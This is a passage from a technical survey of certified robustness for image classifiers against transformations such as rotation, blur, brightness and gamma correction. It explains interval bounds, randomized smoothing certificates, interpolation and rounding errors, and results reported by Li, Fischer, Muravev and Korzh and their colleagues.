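The verifier first bounds each pixel's value with an interval, and together the intervals form a box. This works unusually well when each pixel moves independently, because intervals ignore correlations between pixels and here there are none. For a grey image, the box then contains exactly the images that the displacements can produce. Its limits are also easy to find, because the verifier only has to check a few candidate points on the boundary of the area each pixel can reach. A pixel's highest and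 lowest values always lie on that boundary, since interpolation within one cell of the pixel grid is linear in the horizontal position when the vertical one is fixed, and vice versa.

Independent displacements can tear an image into visible fragments, however, and a realistic deformation is smoother than that. Ruoss and colleagues therefore add a condition that neighbouring displacements differ by at most γ. This makes the pixels depend on one another again, so lines become useful. In their toy network, replacing the constant 0.125 in the second neuron by −0.125 leaves the interval limits on the pixels too weak, since the margin could now be −0.125. Let v and w be the horizontal displacements of the two pixels, each between −0.5 and 0.5. Linear bounds on the pixels give a margin of at least

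0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v,

which can still be −0.125 if v and w are free to take opposite extremes. With the condition that they differ by at most 0.25, the same expression can't fall below 0.0625, and the certificate goes through.

The condition also helped on full-sized networks. For displacements of up to 0.4 pixels in each direction on one MNIST network, DeepPoly certified 6% of images without it, 40% with γ = 0.1 and 77% with γ = 0.001. DeepPoly's average time rose from 0.8 to 12 seconds per image. A slower verifier, which follows every ReLU exactly, improved from 89% to 99%. On a CIFAR-10 network, the exact verifier improved from 38% to 69% while its time rose from 59 to 294 seconds, but that network's ordinary accuracy was only 42.6%.

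These deformations are very small. A rotation by about 2° moves the corner pixels of an MNIST image by half a pixel in each direction, which is the largest displacement for which Ruoss and colleagues report results with the smoothness condition. Neighbouring displacements in such a rotation differ by about 0.037, so the strictest settings of γ, which have the highest certified rates, exclude it. Ruoss and colleagues allow an image to deform in 1,568 ways, but over a range many times smaller than the one DeepG covers with its single angle.

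### Rounding

All these proofs treat the network and the transformation as exact functions of real numbers. Computers round after every operation, so the network that actually runs is a slightly different function. A verifier can account for this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes it somewhat slower and its bounds somewhat looser. It must do this both when it encloses the images and when it passes the enclosure through the network. The main texts of the DeepG and Super-DeepG papers do not mention rounding, and neither paper claims to round bounds this way for its enclosure, so their certificates, as published, are proofs about the mathematical model of the classifier.

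Ruoss and colleagues require exact formulas for their candidate points, because an approximate search might miss the true extreme and make the bounds unsound. But when displacements are measured by straight-line distance, the formula requires the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. They compute these with the Durand–Kerner method, which is itself a numerical approximation, and give no bound on its error.

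Rounding errors are usually much smaller than the margins, so they would rarely make a certificate false, but they may still affect how well a verifier performs. FGV plateaus at 23% on CIFAR-10, although Super-DeepG proved 65 of the 100 images robust. In exact arithmetic, FGV should eventually certify all 65, because the box around each slice shrinks towards a single image as the slices shrink. Cohen and colleagues don't explain why it stops. The slices may have become too thin for the computer's numbers. A slice of 0.000002° moves a point 15 pixels from the centre by about 0.0000005 pixels. In the 32-bit format common on GPUs, neighbouring numbers near 15 are about 0.000001 apart. If FGV uses that format, its narrowest slices are finer than the coordinates it can represent, and thinner ones would not tighten the bounds further.

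## Random smoothing for transformations that compose exactly

Randomized smoothing runs a network many times on randomly transformed copies of the image and builds a new classifier from the results. It treats the network as a black box and does not trace bounds through its layers, but the proof applies to the new classifier, not the original network.

Let h be any image classifier, here called the base classifier. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier g draws random parameters ε, computes the transformed image φ(x, ε) for each draw, runs h on every result and returns the most frequent label. In symbols, g(x) is the class y with the largest value of

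q_y(x) = P( h(φ(x, ε)) = y ).

For brightness, φ(x, b) = x + b, and ε could come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. If h fails only in a narrow band of brightness values, few draws of ε fall in that band, so g still returns the right label.

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a certificate of this kind for smoothing with random noise added to each pixel separately. Li and colleagues extended it to smoothing over the parameters of a transformation.

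### An attack as a shift of the distribution

Suppose an attacker brightens x by a before g receives it. The smoothed classifier then adds its own random shift ε, and

(x + a) + ε = x + (a + ε).

So g still runs h on the images x + z, for all numbers z. The attack changes only how often each z comes up, because the draws now centre on a instead of 0. The network matters only through the values of z for which it labels x + z correctly, and these form a set of points on a line.

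The argument needs two applications of the transformation to equal one application with another parameter. Li and colleagues call such a transformation resolvable and write the condition as

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)),

where γ_α is a smooth, one-to-one function that combines the two parameters. If γ_α(β) = α + β, the transformation is additive. Brightness is additive. Rotation isn't resolvable, because of the smearing described earlier.

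### The worst base classifier

Let G be the set of z for which h classifies x + z correctly. Without an attack, a random z lands in G with probability at least p_A, and h returns each other class with probability at most p_B. We don't know where G lies on the line, so the proof must assume the least favourable position.

For a shift a to the right, compare how likely each z is after the attack and before it. The ratio of the two densities is

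exp( az/σ² − a²/(2σ²) ),

which grows with z. The attack therefore takes probability away from small values of z and gives it to large ones. G loses the most if it consists of the smallest values, that is, all z up to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, guarantees that no other set of the same probability loses more. After the attack, the correct class still has a probability of at least

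Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − a/σ ).

A rival class gains the most if it occupies the largest values of z, and its probability can then rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + a/σ). The prediction holds as long as the first number is above the second, so the certificate covers all brightness shifts with

|a| < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

With σ = 0.3, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the certified radius is 0.15 × (1.645 + 1.645) ≈ 0.49. For a shift of 0.4, the classifier still predicts the correct class on at least Φ(1.645 − 1.333) ≈ 62% of the draws.

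A base classifier h could classify correctly below the threshold and incorrectly above it, so improving this formula requires knowing more about h than p_A and p_B. The proof also covers the values between those tested, because a small shift of the distribution moves only a little probability, so the probabilities of g can't change abruptly.

### Blur, and why its noise should be one-sided

Applying a Gaussian blur with squared radius α and then another with squared radius β gives the same image as blurring once with squared radius α + β, just as the variances of independent random errors add. An attacker can only add blur, so ε should never be negative either. Li and colleagues draw ε from an exponential distribution, with density λe^(−λz) for z ≥ 0.

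If the attacker adds blur α, the total blur α + ε is never below α. The density ratio is therefore 0 for z below α, and the constant e^(λα) above it. In the worst case, h is right for every blur below α, which no longer helps, since g will never draw such a blur again. These values had a probability of 1 − e^(−λα). That leaves p_A − (1 − e^(−λα)) for correct answers above α, and the attack multiplies this remainder by e^(λα). The correct class ends up with at least

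e^(λα) · ( p_A − 1 + e^(−λα) ) = 1 − e^(λα) · (1 − p_A).

If p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the prediction holds as long as this exceeds one half, which gives

α < (1/λ) · ln( 1 / (2(1 − p_A)) ).

Li and colleagues prove a general bound of −ln(1 − p_A + p_B)/λ. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A gives −ln(2 − 2p_A)/λ. With λ = 1 and p_A = 0.95, the limit is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which corresponds to a blur radius of about 1.5 pixels.

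Their formulas also let us compare smoothing distributions. The table gives the certified range for a single additive parameter when every distribution has variance 1 and p_B = 1 − p_A.

| Smoothing distribution | Range at p_A = 0.95 | Range at p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.56 | 1.70 |
| Laplace | 1.63 | 2.77 |
| Gaussian | 1.64 | 2.33 |
| Folded Gaussian (positive half only) | 2.13 | 3.15 |
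| Exponential | 2.30 | 3.91 |

The last two cover changes in one direction only, which is enough for blur. The comparison assumes that h is equally accurate under each kind of noise, which may not be true in practice. But when Li and colleagues certified blur with exponential, uniform and folded Gaussian noise of equal variance, exponential noise gave the largest average certified range on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

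A wide certificate requires a base classifier that works well beyond the certified range. For the blur bound to reach α, the probability that h fails must be less than half the probability that the blur exceeds α, so h has to be right on more than half of the blurs stronger than α. On ImageNet with blurs up to α = 36, Li and colleagues certified 51.6% of images using exponential noise with mean 10, but 0.0% with mean 5. Noise with mean 5 exceeds 36 in fewer than one draw in 1,300, so the strong blurs on which the certificate depends hardly ever appear in training. With mean 20, they certified 48.4%, because the stronger blur reduced accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 63.4% at mean 5 to 59.2% at mean 10 and 53.2% at mean 20, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network.

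### Estimating the probabilities

Computing p_A exactly would require running h on infinitely many transformed images, so the verifier draws a finite sample, counts the correct answers and computes a lower bound that exceeds the true probability in at most 0.1% of cases. It then usually sets p_B to 1 minus this bound. If 950 of 1,000 draws are correct, the lower bound is about 0.925, and for σ = 0.3 the brightness radius shrinks to 0.43 from the 0.49 that p_A = 0.95 would give. With 95,000 correct draws out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.948 and the radius stays at 0.49.

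The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 draws are correct, the bound is only about 0.99993, so Gaussian smoothing can't certify a radius beyond 3.81σ. Li and colleagues tried to certify ImageNet photographs against shifts of up to 100 pixels. With σ = 20 pixels, the cap was about 76 pixels, so no network could have certified any images with that many samples. They certified 0.0%, although accuracy on unshifted photographs was 70.0%. With σ = 30, the cap rose to 114 pixels and they certified 50.0%.

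The 0.1% covers only the chance that this sample is unrepresentative. It doesn't cover the possibility that the transformation fails to compose exactly, or sampling error when the classifier is in use. The theorem applies to the ideal g, which uses exact probabilities, but a real system draws a new sample for every image and may get a different majority. Near the edge of the certified range, such as at a brightness shift of 0.49 in the example above, the correct class may keep only 50.5% of the draws. A sample of 1,000 would then miss the majority more than a third of the time. A system can abstain when the vote is close, but the attacker has then still prevented an answer.

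Sampling is also slow. Li and colleagues report that certifying one ImageNet photograph takes about 200 to 2,000 seconds. However, they certified a standard 50-layer network on full-sized photographs, whereas the deterministic methods of the previous section handle only much smaller images.

### Gamma correction

Some parameters multiply instead of adding. Gamma correction raises every pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 1, to a power γ, which brightens the picture if γ is below 1 and darkens it if γ is above 1. Two corrections combine as

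(x^γ)^β = x^(γβ).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so one could smooth log γ with Gaussian noise and use the brightness formula. In *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, Muravev and Petiushko (2021) instead smooth over γ directly, drawing it from a Rayleigh distribution, which takes only positive values and has the distribution function F(z) = 1 − e^(−z²/(2σ²)). They choose σ so that the median is 1, the value that leaves the image unchanged.

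An attack with γ above 1 multiplies every draw by γ. In the worst case h is right for all values up to F⁻¹(p_A), and the correct class keeps its majority as long as γ is less than F⁻¹(p_A)/F⁻¹(½). Working out both directions gives the range

√( ln p_A / ln ½ ) < γ < √( ln(1 − p_A) / ln ½ ).

For p_A = 0.9, the certified range of γ runs from 0.39 to 1.82, which allows a decrease by a factor of 2.6 but an increase by a factor of only 1.8. In Muravev and Petiushko's CIFAR-10 experiments, Rayleigh noise gave better certificates than Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise for small γ, but not for all values.

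They also tested how much robustness smoothing adds. They trained a network on gamma-corrected images and attacked it with and without smoothing, raising or lowering γ in small steps until the label changed. Both versions withstood almost the same range of γ, so smoothing added little to the robustness from training but made it provable.

### Clipping, rounding and image edges

The proofs assume that transformations compose exactly, but clipping pixel values to the range an image file can store can break this assumption for brightness and contrast. For example, if an attacker adds 0.1 to a pixel of 0.95, clipping reduces the result from 1.05 to 1.00. A smoothing draw of −0.1 then gives 0.90, whereas the theorem assumes that the two shifts cancel and return the pixel to 0.95.

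The formula of Li and colleagues does not clip pixel values, so their certificates cover an attacker who can pass any numbers to the classifier, even ones an image file can't hold. The certificates also cover a saved file if the change keeps every pixel within the valid range, but shifts of up to 40% of the scale will push pixels in many photographs to the limit. Muravev and Petiushko cite TSS as an example of work that ignores interpolation, rounding and clipping, a setting they call "idealized".

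Gamma correction keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so only rounding prevents it from composing exactly. Common image formats store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A dark pixel with the value 10 becomes 0.39 on this scale after a correction with γ = 2, and the file stores 0. No second correction can recover the 10 from that 0, whereas in exact arithmetic a correction with γ = ½ would.

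Muravev and Petiushko handle the rounding error with a second layer of smoothing. They first add Gaussian noise to the pixels, which makes the inner classifier robust to any change below a certain Euclidean size, and then smooth that classifier over γ. The inner certificate must cover the rounding error. On CIFAR-10 they estimated that, in 90% of cases, the error stays below 0.18 for attacks with γ between 0.86 and 1.15, and below 0.22 for γ between 0.71 and 1.33. They count the other 10% as possible mistakes and subtract that share from p_A.

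Certified accuracy dropped considerably. Every gamma draw now needs its own set of noise draws, so the two sample sizes multiply, and the network must classify images correctly under noise as well as gamma correction. The guarantee is also weaker than the certificates discussed so far, because the 90% is an average over the data. For an individual photograph, the rounding error may exceed the limit most of the time. Muravev and Petiushko note that one could calculate the error for each image separately, but they report results using the average.

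Translation has a similar problem at the edges. Li and colleagues rely on mirror filling to make shifts additive, but a three-pixel example casts doubt on this. Moving the row 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 one place to the right gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, and moving it back gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.5. The 0.9 is lost once it leaves the frame. Shifts would add exactly if pixels that leave on one side came back on the other. With mirror filling, the smoothing certificates for translation are an approximation, and checking every shift individually is the safer proof.

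Blur has a milder version of the problem. When one Gaussian blur follows another, their squared radii add exactly in theory, but software samples the Gaussian curve at whole pixels and cuts off its tails, so the rule is only nearly exact.

### Several transformations at once

Separate certificates for brightness and blur do not cover an image that is both brighter and blurrier, because that image belongs to neither perturbation set. The two certificates also apply to different classifiers, one smoothed over brightness and the other over blur.

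A joint certificate needs a classifier smoothed over both. The two proofs above then combine. The blur multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by e^(λα), and the brightness shift has to fit into what remains:

|b| < σ · Φ⁻¹( 1 − (1 − p_A) · e^(λα) ).

With σ = 0.3, λ = 1 and p_A = 0.95 as before, the limit on brightness is 0.49 without blur, 0.33 with a blur of α = 1, and 0.10 with α = 2. A brightness shift of 0.4 combined with a blur of α = 2 is therefore outside the joint certificate, although each change alone is within its own range. Also, p_A will usually be lower, because the base classifier has to handle both kinds of noise at once.

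Contrast is more awkward. If the attacker applies contrast k and brightness b, and the smoothing then applies k′ and b′, the result is

e^(k′) · ( e^k · (x + b) + b′ ) = e^(k + k′) · ( x + b + e^(−k) · b′ ).

The contrast numbers add, but the attack also rescales the random brightness b′ by e^(−k). With k = −0.5, which lowers the contrast to 61%, the brightness noise becomes 65% wider. Li and colleagues first compute how much probability the correct class can lose when the noise changes width, and then apply the usual argument for a shift.

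The first step can shrink the certified range considerably. In the worst case, h is right only in a middle band of brightness values, and the wider noise lowers p_A from 0.95 to 0.77. Gaussian contrast noise with σ = 0.4 then allows a contrast change of only 0.4 × Φ⁻¹(0.77) ≈ 0.29, so the certificate fails for k = −0.5. If the classifier smoothed over contrast alone with p_A = 0.95, the limit would be 0.66. Li and colleagues slightly loosen the condition for a single pair (k, b) so that it gets steadily harder to meet as either change grows. Checking two corners is then enough to certify a whole rectangle of contrast and brightness values.

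The combination of contrast, brightness, translation and blur is still resolvable in their framework, subject to the caveats about edges and clipping. The table shows their 2021 results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

| Transformation | Range | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
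| Gaussian blur | α up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| All four | α up to 10, up to 10 pixels, ±20% each | 32.8% | 47.4% |

The combination has the lowest certified accuracy even though every range in it is much narrower. Part of the drop reflects real weakness, since attacks also succeed more often. The rest is uncertainty, because 14.6% of the images have neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack, compared with 0.4% for brightness alone. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 87.0% for brightness shifts of up to 40% and 58.2% for all four transformations combined, with α up to 1, shifts of up to 5 pixels, and contrast and brightness changes of up to 10%.

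### General Lipschitz

The method of Li and colleagues needs a new derivation for each combination of transformations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the derivation with a numerical procedure. The procedure bounds how steeply the probability of the correct class can fall at each point as the attack grows from zero to its full size.

For brightness with Gaussian noise, this can be done by hand. When the correct class has probability q, the worst base classifier makes q fall at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/σ, where φ now stands for the normal density, so Φ⁻¹(q) falls by at most 1/σ per unit of brightness. Since Φ⁻¹(q) starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A), brightness must shift by at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A) before it reaches 0 and the correct class loses its majority. With the same numbers as before, this shift is again 0.49.

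For harder combinations, Korzh and colleagues find the worst slope by sampling. They sort the sampled transformations by how strongly each would affect the slope, then assume that the base classifier is right on exactly those with the largest effect. They compare the results with TSS on ImageNet, using 1,000 samples per image for both methods.

| Transformation | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS |
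|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Gaussian blur | 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% |
| Translation | ±56 pixels | 49% | 28% |
| Contrast and brightness | 0.6 to 1.4, ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Brightness and translation | ±0.2, ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |

With 500 test images, differences of one to three points could easily be chance. The results on CIFAR-10 were also close, with 86.8% against 86.6% for brightness and 75.4% against 74.2% for blur, where TSS was ahead. The large differences on ImageNet all involve translation.

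For all four transformations together, Korzh and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 20% and listed no result for TSS, although Li and colleagues had reported 32.8% with TSS in 2021 for the same four transformations over wider ranges. Korzh and colleagues allowed shifts of only up to 3 pixels, brightness changes of up to 0.1 and contrast changes of up to 5%. The two experiments used different training and numbers of samples, so they don't show which method is better.

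Adding transformations didn't always lower the result in Korzh and colleagues' experiments. Contrast and translation together reached 9%, and adding brightness gave 6%, both below the 20% for all four transformations. This is probably because the ranges were several times wider in these two cases. They describe the classifiers for wide contrast changes combined with translation as "over smoothed". The random changes are so strong that the correct class often gets less than half of the draws, which makes a certificate impossible at any radius.

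The numerical procedure used by Korzh and colleagues also introduces error. As in TSS, the stated 99.9% confidence covers the estimate of the class probability. It does not cover the slope bounds, which are computed from a separate sample and by interpolating between grid points. They show that the computed curves barely change once the sample is large, and suggest a standard inequality for bounding the remaining error. Unless a user adds such a bound, the certificates depend on one more approximation than those derived by formula.

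## Random smoothing when resampling breaks composition

The smoothing certificates for brightness and blur require an attack followed by a random transformation to equal a single transformation of the same kind. Rotation visibly breaks this rule. If we rotate the earlier 5 by 5 image, which has one white pixel, by 30° and then by −30°, exact geometry would give back the original. With bilinear interpolation, the white pixel ends up with a value of about 0.30, and the rest of its brightness spreads to its neighbours. The Euclidean distance from the original is about 0.76.

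Suppose an attacker rotates an image x by γ before passing it to a classifier smoothed over random angles β. The base classifier sees images that have been interpolated twice, none of which occur among the single rotations of x. The verifier measured p_A on single rotations, so p_A does not bound the base classifier's behavior on the twice-interpolated images. Scaling has the same problem.

The failure also affects what a certificate for a received image guarantees about the original. With norm balls, if x′ is within distance r of x, then x is within r of x′. Certifying the ball of radius r around a received image x′ therefore guarantees that the unknown original x would get the same label. This argument fails for rotations because rotating x′ back doesn't recover x.

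### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, repair the argument with a second layer of smoothing. Write T_γ(x) for x after a rotation by γ with interpolation. The interpolation error is the difference between rotating twice and rotating once by the combined angle:

e(β, γ) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x).

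Suppose the Euclidean size of this error never exceeds E, and the base classifier keeps its label under every pixel change of size up to E around the once-rotated image, T_{β+γ}(x). The classifier then gives T_β(T_γ(x)) the same label as T_{β+γ}(x). The shift argument only requires the labels to behave as if rotations composed exactly, so it still holds even though the images differ.

Ordinary smoothing with pixel noise produces a classifier with this property. The full system therefore rotates the image by random angles and adds many patterns of noise to each rotated copy. It takes a vote among the noisy copies at each angle, then a vote across angles. If the angles have a standard deviation of 30°, certifying rotations of up to 30° requires the correct class to win at about 84% of the angles or more. Muravev and Petiushko later used the same two layers of smoothing to guard against rounding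 errors.

A bound E that holds for every random angle would be hard to compute tightly. Fischer and colleagues let the bound fail for a small share ρ of the angles, then subtract ρ from p_A and add it to p_B. With their ρ of 0.001, a p_A of 0.95 drops only to 0.949.

The two layers multiply the computation. On photographs, Fischer and colleagues used 50 angles and 2,500 noise patterns per angle, or 125,000 runs of the network for one image, which took about 100 seconds on their 2020 hardware. Fifty angles is close to the minimum, because under their limit on errors they could certify 30° only if at most one of the 50 angles failed. On CIFAR-10, using 200 angles instead of 50 raised certified accuracy at 30° from 19% to 25%, and the time per image from 90 to 351 seconds.

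Each noise vote can go wrong, and a false inner certificate could corrupt one of the votes the outer estimate counts. Fischer and colleagues allow a total failure probability of 1%. They reserve half of it for the estimates over angles and divide the other half equally among the angles, so with 50 angles, each inner certificate is allowed a 0.01% chance of failure.

### Where the error bound comes from

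The guarantee depends on how one obtains E, and Fischer and colleagues offer several versions.

BaseSPT smooths over rotation angles but ignores the interpolation error, so it doesn't guarantee robustness. It still worked well as a heuristic. Rotations of up to 30° reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 91% to 26%, and BaseSPT raised it to 85%. On ImageNet, BaseSPT raised accuracy under attack from 56% to 76%, equal to the network's accuracy on unrotated photographs. However, the attack used angles selected to fool the unsmoothed network, so an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier might reduce accuracy further.

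DistSPT estimates the error from data. One version finds a single E that holds for, say, 99% of images of a given kind. A certificate for a new image is then valid with that probability, even if an attacker has already rotated the image. The other version computes a separate E for each test image. These values are smaller, which makes certificates easier to obtain, but computing them requires the unrotated original. This version therefore certifies accuracy on the test set, which should carry over to similar images, but it can't certify any particular image that arrives later. Fischer and colleagues point out that DeepG and the smoothing methods of Li and colleagues also give this kind of guarantee.

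IndivSPT certifies the image it receives without seeing the original, by working backwards from the received pixels to limits on the original ones. Suppose a received pixel has the value 0.9 and the original pixel p had 70% of the weight in the interpolation. The other pixels can have added at most 0.3, so p must be at least 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86. Repeating this for every pixel and every possible angle gives a set of candidate originals, and interval arithmetic then bounds the interpolation error over that set. The bound is sound but can be loose. On MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, the classifier was right on 82% and IndivSPT certified 81%. For shifts of up to one pixel, including fractional shifts, the figures were 75% and 59%.

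The best-known result is for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. Fischer and colleagues report certified robustness to rotations of up to 30° for 50% of inputs, using DistSPT with an E of 1.35 that holds for 99% of images. But computing the worst error over all attack angles took too long for large photographs, so they used the worst of ten random angles. They acknowledge that this formally restricts the certificate to random attacks. An attacker who searches for a bad angle is outside it, so the 50% is not certified accuracy in the sense used here. (An implementation bug affected the version in the conference proceedings; the numbers given here are the corrected ones.)

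With the same settings, the figure for the full 1,000-class ImageNet was only 6%. Image size and E were the same, but the base network labelled 38% of the images correctly, compared with 78% on Restricted ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the base classifier's robustness, rather than image size, limits their method.

They also tried to reduce the interpolation error by blacking out the corners of every image and blurring it slightly before classifying it. The blur is there because interpolation damages sharp detail most, and a single white pixel on a black background is close to the worst case.

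### Covering the range with certified balls

Li and colleagues avoid rotating twice by smoothing the classifier with pixel noise alone, so only the attacker rotates the image. The perturbation set is then the curve of images T_α(x) for all angles α in the range. A pixel-noise certificate at one angle covers a Euclidean ball around that rotated image. If the balls around a finite number of angles cover the whole curve, the classifier predicts the same class at every angle.

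This works because the image at any angle equals the image at another angle plus a difference, and adding differences composes exactly. Li and colleagues call transformations that can be rewritten this way differentially resolvable. The class includes every transformation whose pixel values change continuously with its parameter, such as rotation and scaling.

As a hypothetical example, suppose rotating a photograph changes it by a Euclidean distance of at most 2 per degree. The verifier samples angles 0.4° apart and obtains a certified radius of 0.5 at each. Every angle is within 0.2° of a sample, so every rotated image is within 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 of a sampled one. That is less than 0.5, so the certified radii cover every image in the range. Covering ±30° takes 151 samples. If the samples were 0.5° apart, the largest distance could equal the radius of 0.5, and the proof would fail.

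In general, the certificate holds if M < R, where M is the largest gap and R is the smallest certified radius:

R = (σ/2) · min over i of ( Φ⁻¹(p_A at angle αᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B at angle αᵢ) ).

With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the base classifier to be right on about 84% of the noisy copies at the angle where it is least accurate.

The value of 2 per degree has to come from somewhere. Li and colleagues obtain M with a second, finer set of angles between each pair of samples. At these angles they only rotate the image and measure its squared distance to the two neighbouring samples, without running the classifier. A Lipschitz constant L then limits how far the squared distance can rise between two of the finer angles. If it has the values d₁ and d₂ at the ends of a step of width w, it can't exceed

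(d₁ + d₂)/2 + L · w/2

anywhere in between. The formula in the paper adds L · w, which is twice what the argument needs and therefore safe.

In the invented example, suppose the distance grows by 2 per degree. The squared distance at t degrees from a sample is then 4t², and its slope reaches 3.2 over a gap of 0.4°, so L = 3.2. With ten finer steps, the paper's formula gives a bound of 0.1312 + 3.2 × 0.04 ≈ 0.259. The square root, which bounds M, is about 0.51, slightly more than the radius of 0.5, so certification fails. With a hundred steps, the bound on M falls to 0.41, close to the true value of 0.4, and certification succeeds.

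For rotation, Li and colleagues derive L by adding up a contribution from every pixel and colour channel:

2 × (distance from the centre) × (largest contrast between neighbouring source pixels) × (largest source value).

A pixel far from the centre moves further per degree of rotation, and its value changes faster where the image has sharp edges. The verifier looks up the contrast and the largest value only along the short path the pixel's source traces between two sampled angles, which keeps L small in smooth parts of the image.

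Dividing the angles into coarse and fine saves most of the computation. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues give an example with 556 coarse angles and 200 finer ones between each adjacent pair. The classifier runs only on the 556 coarse angles, with up to 10,000 noisy copies at each. Bounding M took less than 2 seconds per image, and the bound doesn't depend on the classifier, so it can be reused for any network. The verifier also stops sampling at an angle once it has shown that the radius exceeds M, and abandons the image at the first angle where the check fails.

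With hundreds of separate estimates, at least one is more likely to be wrong. The simplest way to keep the total failure probability within TSS's 0.1% limit is to divide that limit equally among the estimates, as Fischer and colleagues do with their inner certificates. With the 151 angles in the example, each estimate may then fail with a probability of about 0.00066%. This reduces the certified radius only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 when σ = 0.5 and all 10,000 votes are correct.

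This proof does not strictly need to share the allowed error among the angles, because the certificate requires every angle to pass. If the classifier fails somewhere in the range, the sampled angle nearest to that point has a true radius no larger than the gap. A false certificate therefore requires the test at that angle to go wrong, so limiting the chance of error to 0.1% per angle also limits it to 0.1% for the whole range. This does not hold for the two-layer method, where a wrong vote at any angle can inflate the outer count.

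### What the covering proof achieves on photographs

In 2021, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of 500 ImageNet photographs against all rotations of up to 30°. For comparison, they list DistSPT, the method of Fischer and colleagues, at 16%, and only against random attacks. More computation can make M arbitrarily small, because closer samples leave smaller gaps, but no amount of sampling reduces E, which measures the error from interpolating twice. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, though the two groups also trained their networks differently.

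The choice of noise matters a great deal:

| Standard deviation of the pixel noise | Accuracy on unrotated photographs | Certified accuracy, ±30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

The undefended network labelled 74.4% of the same photographs correctly. The noise must be strong enough for the certified balls to cover the gaps between sampled angles, but strong noise also obscures the picture. Spacing the angles more closely would presumably allow weaker noise and preserve more of the accuracy, but the computation would grow with the number of angles.

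The defence helped little against rotation alone and reduced accuracy against scaling alone. Under the strongest rotation attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the smoothed classifier kept 37.8% accuracy and the undefended network 37.0%. For scaling by up to 30%, the smoothed classifier kept 36.4%, with 26.4% certified, and the undefended network kept 49.8%. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak an attack to do much harm even to an undefended network, while the noise lowers accuracy everywhere. Smoothing helps more when the attacker can also change the brightness. With rotations of up to 30° and brightness shifts of up to 20%, the smoothed classifier kept 36.8%, with 26.8% certified, and the undefended network kept 21.2%.

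These proofs ignore the rounding from saving an image to a file. Rounding typically moves a photograph of this size by a Euclidean distance of about 0.4, a sizeable part of a radius that can't exceed 1.6 at σ = 0.5 with 10,000 samples. A certificate for a saved image would have to add this distance to M. The error estimates of Fischer and colleagues already include rounding.

### Transformations without a usable formula

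The covering argument requires deriving a Lipschitz constant for each transformation. For rotation, the derivation takes a page of geometry. Zoom blur and pixelation, which software carries out as a series of steps, may have no convenient formula from which to derive one. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to imitate the transformation and certifies robustness to the network's version.

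Their surrogate network has the form

τ(θ, x) = H( F₁(θ) + F₂(x) ).

In the surrogate, F₁ turns the transformation's parameter θ into a list of numbers, F₂ does the same for the image, and H turns their sum back into an image. Adding the two lists makes the parameter act like a shift, which is the case smoothing can handle. But applying the surrogate twice means turning the first sum into an image and encoding that image again, which doesn't recover the same numbers. The surrogate therefore doesn't compose exactly either.

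Hao and colleagues deal with the mismatch much as Fischer and colleagues deal with interpolation error, by adding a second kind of noise. One noise source, with standard deviation σ₁, varies the parameter. The other, with standard deviation σ₂, acts inside the surrogate, on the sum that goes into H. If F₁ is linear, as in their experiments, the certified radius is

R = ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) / (2M\*), with M\* = max √( 1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂² ).

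D measures how far the surrogate is from composing exactly. It compares how the encoding of an attacked image and F₁ each move when the attack changes slightly. If D is 0, the formula reduces to the usual one with noise σ₁. In an invented example with σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.2 and D = 0.3, M\* is √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5, so the parameter noise counts as 0.4 instead of 0.5. At p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the radius shrinks from 0.82 to 0.66.

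An attacker will use the real blur, however, and not the surrogate. Hao and colleagues prove that if the two never differ by more than ε, the radius for the real transformation is greater than

R · (1 − Aε),

where A depends on the surrogate's derivatives and not on the classifier. With A = 2 and ε = 0.05, again invented, the radius of 0.66 drops to 0.59.

This correction keeps the guarantee sound only if ε is a true maximum over every image and parameter that the certificate covers. The theorem assumes such an ε but doesn't provide one. A network's error can be measured on its training examples, but it could be larger on an unusual photograph. M\* has a similar problem, because a search that misses the largest value would make the radius too big. Hao and colleagues describe the effect of the approximation error as negligible in practice, and they apply the correction in their results. But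 without rigorous bounds on both ε and M\*, the certificate depends partly on measurement.

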